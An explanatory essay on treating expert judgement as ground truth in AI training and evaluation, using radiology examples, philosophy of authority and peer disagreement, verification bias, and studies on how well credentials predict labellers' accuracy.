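# Expert judgement as ground truth for AI training and evaluation, and what to do when experts conflict

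## What it means to treat experts as the source of truth

Many AI systems learn from answers written by qualified people, and developers then score the systems against other expert answers. For example, a program that reads chest X-rays may learn from films that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not. Developers treat experts' answers as the truth when nobody can observe the right answer directly, or when observing it would be slow or dangerous. How well this works depends on two old philosophical questions, which are why anyone should believe an expert and what to believe when two experts contradict each other.

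### Labels, ground truth and reference standards

A label is the answer attached to one item of data, used to train a model or to score its answers. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines it as the "target variable assigned to a sample". In the X-ray case, the sample is the film, the target variable is whether pneumonia is present, and the label is "yes" or "no".

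Ground truth is the set of labels that developers treat as correct, whether or not they are true. A note in the ISO/IEC standard states that the term does not imply a consistent match between the labelled data and the real-world values. A related ISO/IEC vocabulary, quoted in the Estonian glossary AKIT's entry on ground truth, describes the annotations only as "taken to be correct" and adds that people may refine them as new information appears.

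*Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a paper on how people construct ground truth datasets, traces the phrase "ground truth" to remote sensing, where researchers have used it since the 1960s. One definition from that field limits it to information gathered by measuring at ground level, as opposed to interpreting data collected from a distance. By that definition, a radiologist's reading of a film would not be ground truth, because the radiologist is interpreting an image of the patient's lung rather than measuring the lung itself.

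In medicine, a reference standard is the best available method of establishing the right answer for a case. The US medical regulator, the FDA, uses the term in its January 2025 draft guidance on devices that contain AI, where it describes a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" that can be used to define each patient's true condition. This description is in tension with itself, because the best available answer may still be wrong about the patient's true condition. The agency is more cautious in the rest of the passage, where it asks manufacturers to describe the uncertainty in their reference standard. If clinicians supplied the standard, it also asks manufacturers to report how many took part, their qualifications, the information they saw and how much their answers varied.

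Expert opinion is only one possible source of ground truth. Moore and Toumpanakis explain in *Ground truth* that labels in radiology sometimes come from pathology or laboratory results and sometimes from the opinion of experienced radiologists. Researchers outside AI also rely on expert opinion. *The LEADING guideline* (2025) sets reporting rules for studies in which experts review several sources of information about a patient, often collected over time, and form a "best-estimate" assessment. Researchers often use these assessments to judge the accuracy of another diagnostic measure.

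### Where expert judgement enters an AI system

The most familiar way to treat experts as the source of truth is to train a model on labels they produce, which is called supervised training. The model produces an answer for each item, and the training program compares it with the expert's label and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next answer falls closer to the label. Högberg and colleagues describe a project in which experienced neurologists spent hours painting areas of brain scans by hand, slice by slice, so that engineers could develop programs to mark the same areas automatically. The engineers treated the painted slices as the true values. A model trained this way has no other source for the right answer, so if the neurologists habitually draw a boundary a little too wide, the model will learn to do the same.

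Other tasks have no single correct answer. A chatbot's reply to a worried patient can be good or bad in many ways, so developers ask people which of two replies is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and use its scores to guide the chatbot's training. Alternatively, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "asks how long the fever has lasted", and a grader gives points for each criterion that a reply meets. These points become the reward. The choice of people whose judgement is used matters a good deal. When OpenAI researchers tuned the language model GPT-3 on human preferences in 2022, they employed 40 contractors. Högberg and colleagues cite the researchers' own warning that these people were "clearly not representative" of everyone whom the model would affect.

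Experts also write the answer keys of benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions on which developers compare models. A model's score is how often it agrees with whoever wrote the key. The same labelling effort often supplies data for both training and testing. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, which draws on 30 months spent among AI teams, Florian Jaton (2024) describes how computer scientists doing supervised learning usually build the algorithm with one part of the human-annotated answers and evaluate it on the rest. The FDA likewise says that a reference standard may be used for training, validation or both.

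When the same experts label both the training data and the test data, the test can show whether a model has learned to answer as they do, but it cannot reveal mistakes they share. Suppose the radiologists who labelled a collection of films all tend to miss pneumonia hidden by the heart's shadow. A model trained on half of their labels will learn to miss it too, and when its developers test it on the other half, they will count each miss as a correct answer.

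### The criterion of authority

A criterion of truth is a rule for judging whether a claim is true. William and Mabel Sahakian's survey *Ideas of the Great Philosophers* lists more than a dozen, including coherence, custom, intuition, the test of time and authority. To use authority as the criterion is to accept a claim as true if a properly qualified person makes it.

Hardly anyone could do without relying on experts. Battersby, a philosopher who has written on appeals to authority, points out that most people's grasp of germ theory, plate tectonics or ancient history rests on what experts have told them. He also notes that philosophers have generally opposed such appeals since the beginnings of Western philosophy. Their objection is sound when the appeal is treated as a deduction, because experts make mistakes and so their saying something doesn't guarantee that it is true. The appeal is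 much stronger as an argument about probability, and a small calculation shows why.

Suppose a radiologist reports pneumonia in 80 of every 100 patients who have it and in 10 of every 100 who do not. She reads films from a clinic where one patient in five has the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 200 have pneumonia, and she reports it in 160 of them. She also reports it in 80 of the 800 patients who do not have it. Of her 240 positive reports, 160 are right. A positive report is therefore strong evidence, raising the probability of pneumonia from 20% to about 67%, but a third of these reports are still wrong.

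The same calculation shows why the criterion requires qualification. The radiologist's "yes" is informative only because of the gap between 80 and 10. Someone who cannot read an X-ray would say "pneumonia" about as often for healthy patients as for sick ones, so his "yes" would leave the probability at 20%. Nor can a person become an authority by claiming to be one, since a bad reader can make that claim as easily as a good one. Evidence of the gap has to come from something else, such as training, an examination or a record of past readings, though outsiders often find these hard to judge.

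The Sahakians do not regard authority as infallible, and the failure they point to is conflict: several authorities may reach contradictory conclusions. This is worse than an occasional error. If one qualified person asserts a claim and another qualified person denies it, the rule tells the listener to accept both the claim and its denial. Insisting on qualifications does not help, because both have them. Anything that might break the tie, such as a count of heads or a look at each expert's reasons, has to come from outside the criterion. (The Sahakians list majority rule as a separate criterion, and think it a poor guide to truth.)

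One response is to believe neither expert. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, sets out the argument for this, which grew out of a debate about controversial moral beliefs. Two experts are peers on a question if each regards the other as equally likely to be mistaken about it. When peers disagree, neither has a reason to prefer their own belief to the other's, so it seems both should withhold belief. A person can do that, but when a dataset has a single column for the diagnosis, somebody must fill it in or discard the film.

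### Evidence about the truth, or the meaning of "correct"

People who rely on expert labels may mean that an expert's word is evidence about the truth, or that it defines what "correct" means for the dataset, and they often shift between the two claims. The claims look alike in daily work because both lead a developer to collect a radiologist's answer and train on it. But if the radiologist misreads a scan, the label is wrong under the first claim and still correct under the second.

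Adler (2006), in *Tests of Truth in Philosophy*, distinguishes a definition of truth from a test of it. The statement that a belief is true if it corresponds to reality is a definition, and it doesn't provide a way to check any particular belief. Checking requires a test, such as appeal to an authority. A test can give the wrong result because what is true doesn't depend on the test. If authority is treated as the definition of truth, an authority's judgement can no longer be wrong.

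Defining the correct answer as whatever experts say makes their errors impossible to state, but it doesn't show that they are reliable. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter announced that human cells have 24 pairs of chromosomes. The correct number is 23, but biologists repeated his figure until 1956, and some who counted 23 pairs adjusted or discarded their own data to fit. A dataset of cell photographs labelled by the leading specialists in 1940 would have given the count as 24. Anybody who treats those labels as evidence can say that the specialists were wrong, because the cells have 23 pairs. But if "correct" means "what the specialists wrote", the claim that they were wrong contradicts itself.

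If radiologists have mislabelled 10 films in a test set of 100, a model that reads every film correctly scores 90%, while a model that reproduces the radiologists' answers, mistakes included, scores 100%. Högberg and colleagues mention the puzzle this creates for developers who train and evaluate a model on human labels but hope it will surpass the humans. On the evidence claim, this is a practical problem, and better evidence could show that the model was right. The hope makes no sense on the definition claim, because a model cannot be more correct than the judgements that define what is correct.

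Sometimes a person's word settles the matter. *Who's to Say* gives two examples: a supreme court may have the authority to say whether a law is constitutional, and parents get to say that bedtime is at eight. Some datasets are similar. If a hospital wants a program to predict what its own radiologists will write, then whatever they write is the right answer, including their mistakes. Preferences are a mixed case. A physician who prefers one chatbot reply because its tone is kinder is partly setting the standard, but if she prefers it because the dose is right, she is making a factual claim about the drug, which could be wrong.

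Högberg and colleagues reject the idea that experts are always right, and also the idea that they are neutral sensors. Radiologists disagree with one another, and the same radiologist may read the same image differently on another day. The researchers go further and argue that every ground truth is a human construction. In one of their examples, a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74% accuracy. When its makers merged the types into five, a newly trained model reached 92%, but which scheme is right depends on what the map is for.

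This is persuasive about the choice of question but not about the answer, as another of the paper's examples shows. A widely used dataset sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous using an Audubon Society field guide. Its compiler put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the dataset does not record which ones they were. His choice of two classes was legitimate, and sensible for someone deciding what to eat, but it does not determine whether a mushroom is poisonous. If some of those species are in fact harmless, a model that correctly classifies them as edible is marked wrong, and a researcher who has only the dataset cannot identify these cases.

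### Five radiologists and one film

The two claims also have different implications when experts conflict. In a hypothetical case, five qualified radiologists independently read the same chest X-ray to decide whether the patient has pneumonia. Three say yes and two say no. No other test results are available, and the X-ray will go into a dataset used to train one model and evaluate another.

If the radiologists' reports are evidence about whether the patient has pneumonia, then either the three who say she does or the two who say she does not are wrong. Nobody yet knows which group is wrong, but the answer does not depend on the vote. One way of settling such disputes can therefore be better than another because it finds the correct answer more often.

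If instead a radiologist's judgement makes a label correct, then when two radiologists disagree, "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are both correct. To avoid this contradiction, the developer has to specify whose judgement counts, such as the majority's or the most senior radiologist's. Either rule would make the resulting label correct by definition, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one rule to the other.

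If three of five radiologists see pneumonia on a film and two don't, the developer still has to decide how to label it. The developer could go with the majority and enter "pneumonia", but "no pneumonia" might be better if the two who said no have much stronger track records. The developer could also record the split as 60% yes and 40% no, or send the film back to the five radiologists for discussion.

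## Deciding whether expert opinion should be the reference

The five radiologists who split over one film had only that film to judge from. If the patient had also had a CT scan, which shows the lungs in much more detail than an X-ray, the developer could have taken the label from the scan and ignored the vote. So before deciding how to settle a disagreement between experts, it is worth asking whether the answer needs to come from experts.

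### Other sources for the answer

In its 2022 guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, the FDA lists the sources a manufacturer might use for a reference standard: another device's output, an established test such as a biopsy, a later scan, a later examination of another kind, or a clinician's reading. It asks manufacturers to justify their choice but does not rank the options. One way to rank them is by how well each could show that an expert was wrong.

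Where a mechanical check exists, it takes priority over expert opinion. If a model writes a program to sort lists, running it on a thousand lists shows whether it works, whatever an experienced programmer thinks of the code. A proof checker, software that verifies every step of a formally written proof, does the same in mathematics. But these checks test only what somebody specified. A program can pass every test and still fail on an empty list because the tester forgot to include one, and a valid formal proof may establish a slightly different theorem from the one its author intended.

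Definitive tests and later outcomes come next, and their order depends on the question. A biopsy is better for finding out whether a particular lump is cancer, although pathologists sometimes disagree about what they see under the microscope. But nobody takes a biopsy from a breast that looks normal, so later outcomes are better for checking whether a screening programme missed anything. Outcomes can be ambiguous, too. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) points out that a patient who never returns to her doctor may have recovered because the diagnosis was right, recovered even though it was wrong, or become worse.

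Expert opinion comes last because one expert's reading is a poor way to detect a mistake that other experts share. But it is practical, because a radiologist can label any film in a collection within minutes, without a needle or another dose of radiation.

### When only opinion is left

Some questions have no later outcome against which to check an expert's answer. Doctors judge the age of a child's skeleton by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a medical atlas. Hospitals use different atlases, and Lebovitz and colleagues report that the field has no outside way to check the result. The child's birth certificate can't settle it, because the doctor wants to know whether the bones are ahead of or behind the child's age in years.

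In other cases the outcome comes too late. One of the radiologists in their study said that it takes at least a year to learn whether a negative mammogram was wrong. A developer can avoid the wait by using old images whose outcomes are already known, but this doesn't work for a new disease, such as Covid-19 in early 2020.

Opinion is also unavoidable when the question is what ought to be done. Whether an 85-year-old with mild pneumonia should go into hospital depends partly on her chances of recovery there and at home, which doctors can estimate from past outcomes. It also depends on how much extra risk she would accept to stay at home. No later event can show that the doctor weighed these correctly, and the patient knows better than the doctor how much risk she would accept.

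A developer who has only expert opinion to compare a model with should report the results as agreement. *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation* (2021), a comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, recommends this for any comparison with something less than a reference standard. Accuracy, sensitivity (the share of people with a condition whom a test flags) and specificity (the share of people without it whom the test clears) all imply that the right answers are known. If a model matches the majority of five radiologists on 90 films out of 100, its agreement with the majority is 90%, but its accuracy is unknown.

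According to the same comment, opinion and practice in the medical, laboratory and regulatory community determine what counts as a reference standard. So even a developer who uses biopsies relies on expert opinion that a biopsy is the right test.

### Five AI tools in one hospital

Lebovitz and colleagues watched a group of radiologists lose confidence in expert labels. From January to November 2019, they followed 23 managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital who were deciding whether to adopt AI tools. Most of the managers still read scans themselves. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings, held 22 formal interviews and read more than 150 articles about diagnostic AI.

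The managers had become interested in five tools because the tools had high published scores, mostly AUCs. The AUC is the probability that a tool rates a randomly chosen scan with the disease as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The managers then piloted each tool, comparing its answers with a reference that the hospital put together itself.

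| Tool | Published score | Developers' reference | Hospital's reference in the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.91 and 0.84 for three tumour regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a neuroradiologist | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 for falling within 12 months of the experts | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
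| Chest X-ray triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for another | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammograms | 0.93, which was 0.11 above radiologists | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's reading |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88, about 0.05 above radiologists | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's reading |

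All five pilots disappointed the managers. One manager called the brain tumour tool's outlines "atrocious" because they included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. The paper doesn't report the pilots' scores, so readers cannot tell how far each tool fell short. The same researchers write in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that "several" of the five did extremely poorly.

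The paper's abstract attributes the high published scores to labels from qualified experts, but this is true of only three of the tools. The developers of the two breast tools used biopsies or follow-up, and for those tools the hospital's reference was weaker. If the mammogram tool correctly marked a cancer that the hospital's radiologist had overlooked, the pilot would usually have counted this as a mistake by the tool, so a poor result against such a reference is weak evidence against the tool. One manager said that the tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others.

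The hospital reached no clear decision on the breast tools and went ahead with the other three. The accuracy of those three was still uncertain, but the managers thought the benefits outweighed the risks. One manager said the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool would only reorder the queue of films, so a radiologist would still read every one.

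### Know-what and know-how

Looking for an explanation, the managers began to compare how the labellers worked with how they worked themselves. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the difference as know-what versus know-how. Know-what is knowledge an expert can state as an answer, such as "malignant", and it is all that a label contains. Know-how is the practical skill she uses to reach an answer she can rely on, and she cannot put all of it into words.

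The mammogram tool is the clearest example. In the study behind it, radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that they and the software would have the same evidence. The profession considers it malpractice to read mammograms this way in ordinary practice. A tool that beats radiologists under those conditions might not beat them at work, where a doctor who is unsure about an image can look up last year's, ask a colleague or order another scan.

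This is a good reason to give labellers the information they would normally have. It does not show that missing know-how caused the disappointing pilots, since nobody repeated them with better labels. Models often do worse outside the hospital that built them, for reasons unrelated to who wrote the labels. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites research in which pneumonia detection on chest X-rays varied substantially between hospital systems. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that a sepsis model already in use had an AUC of only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Before its pilot, the bone-age tool had been tested only in the hospital that developed it.

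Observations in one department also cannot show how common the problem is, but a second qualitative study suggests that the worry extends beyond this hospital. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway*, Högberg interviewed 15 researchers who develop medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands, and found that they too assess the quality of the expert judgements behind their datasets.

### Two results that expert labels would have hidden

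Radiologists usually grade arthritis of the knee on a scale that dates from the 1950s. Among patients with the same grade, Black patients report more pain than others. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or the grade leaves out something in the knee. A model trained to reproduce radiologists' grades would not help decide between these explanations, because its grades would leave out the same things.

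The computer scientist Jure Leskovec and his colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the patient's reported pain from the X-ray. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, they used 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 for validation. The training still drew on radiologists' work, because the model also learned to predict 19 features that radiologists had recorded.

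According to slides published by the National Academies, adjusting for the radiologists' grade removed 9% of the gap in pain between Black patients and others, while adjusting for the model's estimate of severity removed 43%, a ratio of 4.7 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The slides also say that researchers seldom use patients' reports of pain because X-rays paired with them are much harder to find than X-rays with radiologists' readings, which every hospital stores.

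A model that predicts pain from knee X-rays shows that the films contain information about pain that the standard grade leaves out, but some of that information may not be about the knee. In Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021), Leskovec concludes that "the pain is in the knee", since otherwise even AI could not have found it in an X-ray. However, researchers at Dartmouth Health used knee X-rays from the same collection to train models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The Medical Independent (2025) reports AUCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees don't show whether someone eats beans, so these models must have used indirect clues, such as differences between X-ray machines. The pain model may have used similar clues, so its success does not prove that the pain is in the knee.

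The second result comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas for them. The researchers counted the cancers that screening found in each group and the interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

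Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the number found at screening or in the interval. With AI support, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and another 1.55 appeared in the interval, so sensitivity was 6.4 / 7.95, or 80.5%. With standard reading the rates were 5.0 and 1.76, and sensitivity was 73.8%. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

If the two radiologists' reading had been the reference, standard reading would have scored 100% by definition, and any extra cancer found with AI support would have counted as a false alarm. Follow-up showed that standard reading in Sweden missed about a quarter of the cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites similar detection rates, about 70%, for the German programme, which also uses two readers.

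The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women, however. Interval cancers fell by 12%, but the confidence interval ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the fall could easily be chance. The trial aimed only to rule out a rise of more than 20%. Although random assignment should have made the two groups about equally healthy, doctors diagnosed roughly 1.2 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, counting both kinds. Some of these extra cancers would probably have surfaced later, and screening is meant to find those early. Others may never have caused harm, and finding them raises sensitivity without helping anybody. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks harmless cancers are unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from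 breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers, so the question remains open.

### When doctors choose whom to test

The best argument for expert labels is that outcomes are often missing, and not at random. The Swedish researchers followed every woman, so they could count cancers even among those whose mammograms had looked normal. Most hospital records don't allow this, because a patient usually has a biopsy or a CT scan after a doctor already suspects something. A dataset of test results therefore leaves out the patients whom nobody suspected of being ill. The FDA calls the resulting error "verification bias."

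In the earlier clinic example, 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and the radiologist reports it in 160 of them and in 80 of the 800 others. This time, only the 240 patients she reports as having pneumonia get a CT scan, and the scan is always right. A developer tests a model on the X-rays. Among the scanned patients, the model flags 150 of the 160 with pneumonia and 48 of the 80 without. Among the 760 unscanned patients, it flags 8 of the 40 with pneumonia and 36 of the 720 without.

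| | Scanned patients only | All patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 150 of 160 = 94% | 158 of 200 = 79% |
| Specificity | 32 of 80 = 40% | 716 of 800 = 89.5% |

The developer sees only the left-hand column, where the figures for sensitivity and specificity are both badly wrong. Sensitivity looks too high because the scanned patients are mostly the obvious cases, and specificity looks too low because the healthy patients among them are the ones whose films a radiologist had already misread. Recording everyone without a scan as healthy would be worse in one respect, because the 8 patients whose pneumonia the model caught and the radiologist missed would count as false alarms.

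A panel of experts can avoid this gap by reading all 1,000 films, but this helps only if the panel recognises some of the 40 cases that the first radiologist missed. It can't if those cases look normal to every radiologist. It is better to scan a random sample of the patients whom nobody suspected of having pneumonia. Scanning 76 of the 760 would find about four with pneumonia, each representing ten in the whole group. An estimate based on four patients is rough, and no doctor could justify giving a riskier test, such as a biopsy, to a random sample of unsuspected patients.

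### Questions for choosing a reference

A developer can work through the choice in this order:

1. What will the score be used to claim? If the claim is about what radiologists would write, their readings are the right reference. If it is about what should be done for a patient, opinion is unavoidable, and some of it should be the patient's. If it is about whether she has pneumonia, go on.
2. Can a machine check the answer? If so, use the check, and have a person confirm that it tests what the developer cares about.
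3. Is there a later outcome or a more definitive test that could prove an expert wrong, and will the result arrive in time? Even a few hundred such cases are worth keeping for the final test of a model that has learned from expert labels.
4. Who decided which patients had that test? If doctors chose them, follow up the others or test a random sample of them. Failing that, limit the claim to patients like those whom doctors chose.
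5. If only experts are left, do they have the information they would use at work? Give them the earlier images and the patient's history, and report the model's agreement with them instead of its accuracy.

For the film that the five radiologists disagreed about, the third question is enough to decide whether to use their opinion as the reference if the patient had a CT scan soon afterwards. If she didn't, the developer has to rely on the radiologists.

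## Choosing who counts as an expert

If the patient never had a CT scan, radiologists have to supply the label, and somebody has to choose them. That person is often an engineer or a project manager who cannot read a chest X-ray. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how someone without the relevant expertise can have good reason to trust one expert over another. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

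### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A hiring manager could ask two applicants to defend opposite readings of the same X-ray. She cannot judge most of what they say, such as whether a faint line marks the edge of a lobe, but she can notice if one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first has greater expertise, though he warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice in debating.

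Judging experts by their arguments alone can also exclude skilled people who can't explain their judgements. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked the nurses how they did it, at first they couldn't say.

Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with a calculation about two experts, X and Y, who both assert the same thing. Applied to pneumonia, the strength of their joint evidence is:

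P(X and Y say yes | pneumonia) / P(X and Y say yes | no pneumonia) = [P(X says yes | pneumonia) / P(X says yes | no pneumonia)] × [P(Y says yes | X says yes, pneumonia) / P(Y says yes | X says yes, no pneumonia)]

For the radiologist in the earlier clinic example, the first bracket is 80% / 10%, or 8. Her "yes" raised the probability of pneumonia to 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. If a second, equally accurate radiologist reads the film independently and also says "yes", the second bracket is also 8, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. If he copies her answer, the second bracket is 1 and the probability stays at 67%. His "yes" also leaves it at 67% if he agrees with her only 60% of the time, as long as he agrees equally often when she is right and when she is wrong.

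Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent experts is not true in general. A follower's agreement can be informative, for example when a junior doctor copies his senior only on the kinds of film she reads well. But he is then more likely to copy her when she is right than when she is wrong, so the second bracket is above 1 and Goldman's formula already gives his agreement some weight. The manager has to find out where the applicants trained and whether they will see one another's answers. Goldman doubts that she can assume independence by default, because people in the same field often learn from the same few teachers.

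Goldman regards a credential as another case of agreement, since examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. A credential is good evidence of training, but it can't reveal an error shared by the whole profession. In 1940, for example, biologists believed that human cells have 24 pairs of chromosomes, so a student who gave the correct number, 23, might well have lost a mark.

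Outsiders can often get evidence of bias more easily. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A labeller's pay can distort her answers too. If she is paid per film, she earns more by rushing, and if she hopes for another contract, she may lean towards the answers she thinks the developer wants. Knowing this seldom helps the manager choose between applicants, though, because she offers them all the same terms.

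Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A layperson cannot check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when he makes it, but anyone in the right place on the right day can see whether it comes true. A manager can likewise compare a radiologist's past readings with later CT scans without learning to read medical images. Goldman worries that novices rarely have access to such records. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. A hiring manager is better placed because she can create a record by giving every applicant the same films with known answers.

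### When experience produces skill

Managers also look for years of experience, which Goldman mentions only as a kind of credential. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, and Klein had studied the successes of firefighters and other professionals, but they agreed that experience produces skilled intuition under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

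A burning building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse, and the fire commander soon finds out whether he read the signs correctly. Long-term political forecasters lack such signs. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's finding that highly educated specialists forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also be misleading. One early twentieth-century physician often predicted correctly which patients on his ward would develop typhoid, but he checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease.

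Kahneman and Klein think medicine is fairly regular, but the feedback doctors get varies from task to task. When a radiologist calls a mammogram suspicious, a biopsy may soon show whether she was right, but when she misses a cancer, she finds out late or never. Over years of practice, she may therefore learn more about her false alarms than about her misses. A physician who grades chatbot replies for a developer may get no feedback on whether her grades were right.

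The same professional can be skilled at one task and poor at another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Experts find it hard to see where their own skill ends, and their confidence is an unreliable guide to their accuracy. Applicants should therefore be tested on the task they will be doing, not just asked how sure they are.

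### Credentials compared with tested performance

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested how well reputation predicts accuracy. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand with 123 specialists in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related fields. After brief introductions, participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions about their subject. Each group then answered five to ten such questions, discussed them, and answered again.

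The participants largely agreed about who the best experts were. Correlations between people's ratings of themselves and their colleagues' ratings of them ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, even though most participants in some workshops were strangers. But the ratings predicted accuracy poorly. In four workshops the highly rated experts gave somewhat better first answers, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.4, and in the other two they gave slightly worse ones. None of these correlations was statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

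They could easily have missed a modest link between status and accuracy, so their data don't show that status is worthless. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, and a score based on five or ten questions is a noisy measure of knowledge, which pulls correlations towards zero. But a modest link would still be of little use to a manager choosing between two particular people.

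A much larger study of doctors who read mammograms found that some facts about readers do predict their accuracy. Gandomkar, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning model based on readers’ characteristics to predict their performances*, collected results from 905 certified readers. Each had read at least one set of 60 cases, 20 with biopsy-confirmed cancer and 40 that were still normal after two years. The average AUC was 0.78 for those who read fewer than 20 cases a week in their ordinary work, 0.84 for those who read 20 to 50, and 0.87 for those who read more than 200. Radiologists averaged 0.83 and breast physicians 0.84, but after adjustment for workload and other factors, radiologists were more likely to score above the median.

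Even weekly volume leaves much of the variation in readers' performance unexplained. The AUCs of readers with fewer than 20 cases a week had a standard deviation of 0.10, so a fairly good reader in that group did as well as the average reader in the busiest group. When Gandomkar and colleagues predicted readers' AUCs from their characteristics and the difficulty of the test set, the predictions correlated at 0.60 with the actual values, accounting for about 36% of the variation. The study also can't show that reading more mammograms improves performance, since weak readers may stop reading them.

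Smaller studies also found no clear link between seniority and accuracy. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* checked X-ray readings against bone biopsies and found no significant link between years of experience and accuracy, though it had only 12 estimates of accuracy. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that title, affiliation and age made no clear difference. Basic training does seem to matter. In the pilot study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a sensitivity of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees.

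How much training a labeller needs depends on the question. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a benchmark for cleaning up collections of skin images, compared medical crowd workers with three experienced dermatologists. The two groups agreed on 96% of the images when asked whether a picture was off-topic or a near-duplicate, but on only 67% when asked whether the existing diagnosis was wrong.

### How recent projects recruit

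According to the practitioners in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), choosing who labels the data is the biggest decision in managing the work. Many regarded human experts as the gold standard but couldn't afford to use them regularly.

Medical projects mostly recruit by licence and seniority. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians to build HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics for grading a model's replies. According to the National Law Review's *HealthBench*, the physicians cover 26 specialties and have practised in 60 countries. OpenAI also published names, and Becker's listed some of them with their hospitals in *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. Publishing names lets outsiders check that the physicians exist and hold their stated posts, but it doesn't show how well they judge a chatbot's answer.

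Physicians recruited as experts vary widely in experience. *SafeMed-R1* (2026), a medical language model, used 160 physicians to review questions and answers, and 47% of them were residents in their first or second year. Reviewers needed a degree in clinical medicine and the ability to spot errors in medical questions. *LiveClin* (2026), a clinical benchmark, used 239 licensed physicians. Attending physicians from leading hospitals assessed each question, and senior physicians inspected their work. This cost about $42,000 in total, at $24 an hour. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, used 141 licensed physicians and had a second physician review every case. Senior clinicians then audited about a fifth of the cases that remained after screening with AI models. Review by a colleague catches slips, but agreement between experts is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when one expert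 has seen the other's answer first.

Two sets of exam questions tested expertise more directly. For one of them, GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, Rein and colleagues asked specialists to answer questions written by others in their field. Skilled people from other fields also tried the questions, with access to the web, and spent more than half an hour on each on average. The specialists got 65% right and the outsiders 34%. This gap is the kind of evidence that the criterion of authority requires, because it shows that the specialists know something the outsiders can't easily look up.

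Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, used language models as the outsiders. They rejected any submitted question that the leading models could answer, and sent the rest to graduate-level reviewers and then to the organisers and expert reviewers. The first step removes easy questions but doesn't show that the official answers are correct, because the models will also fail questions whose official answers are wrong.

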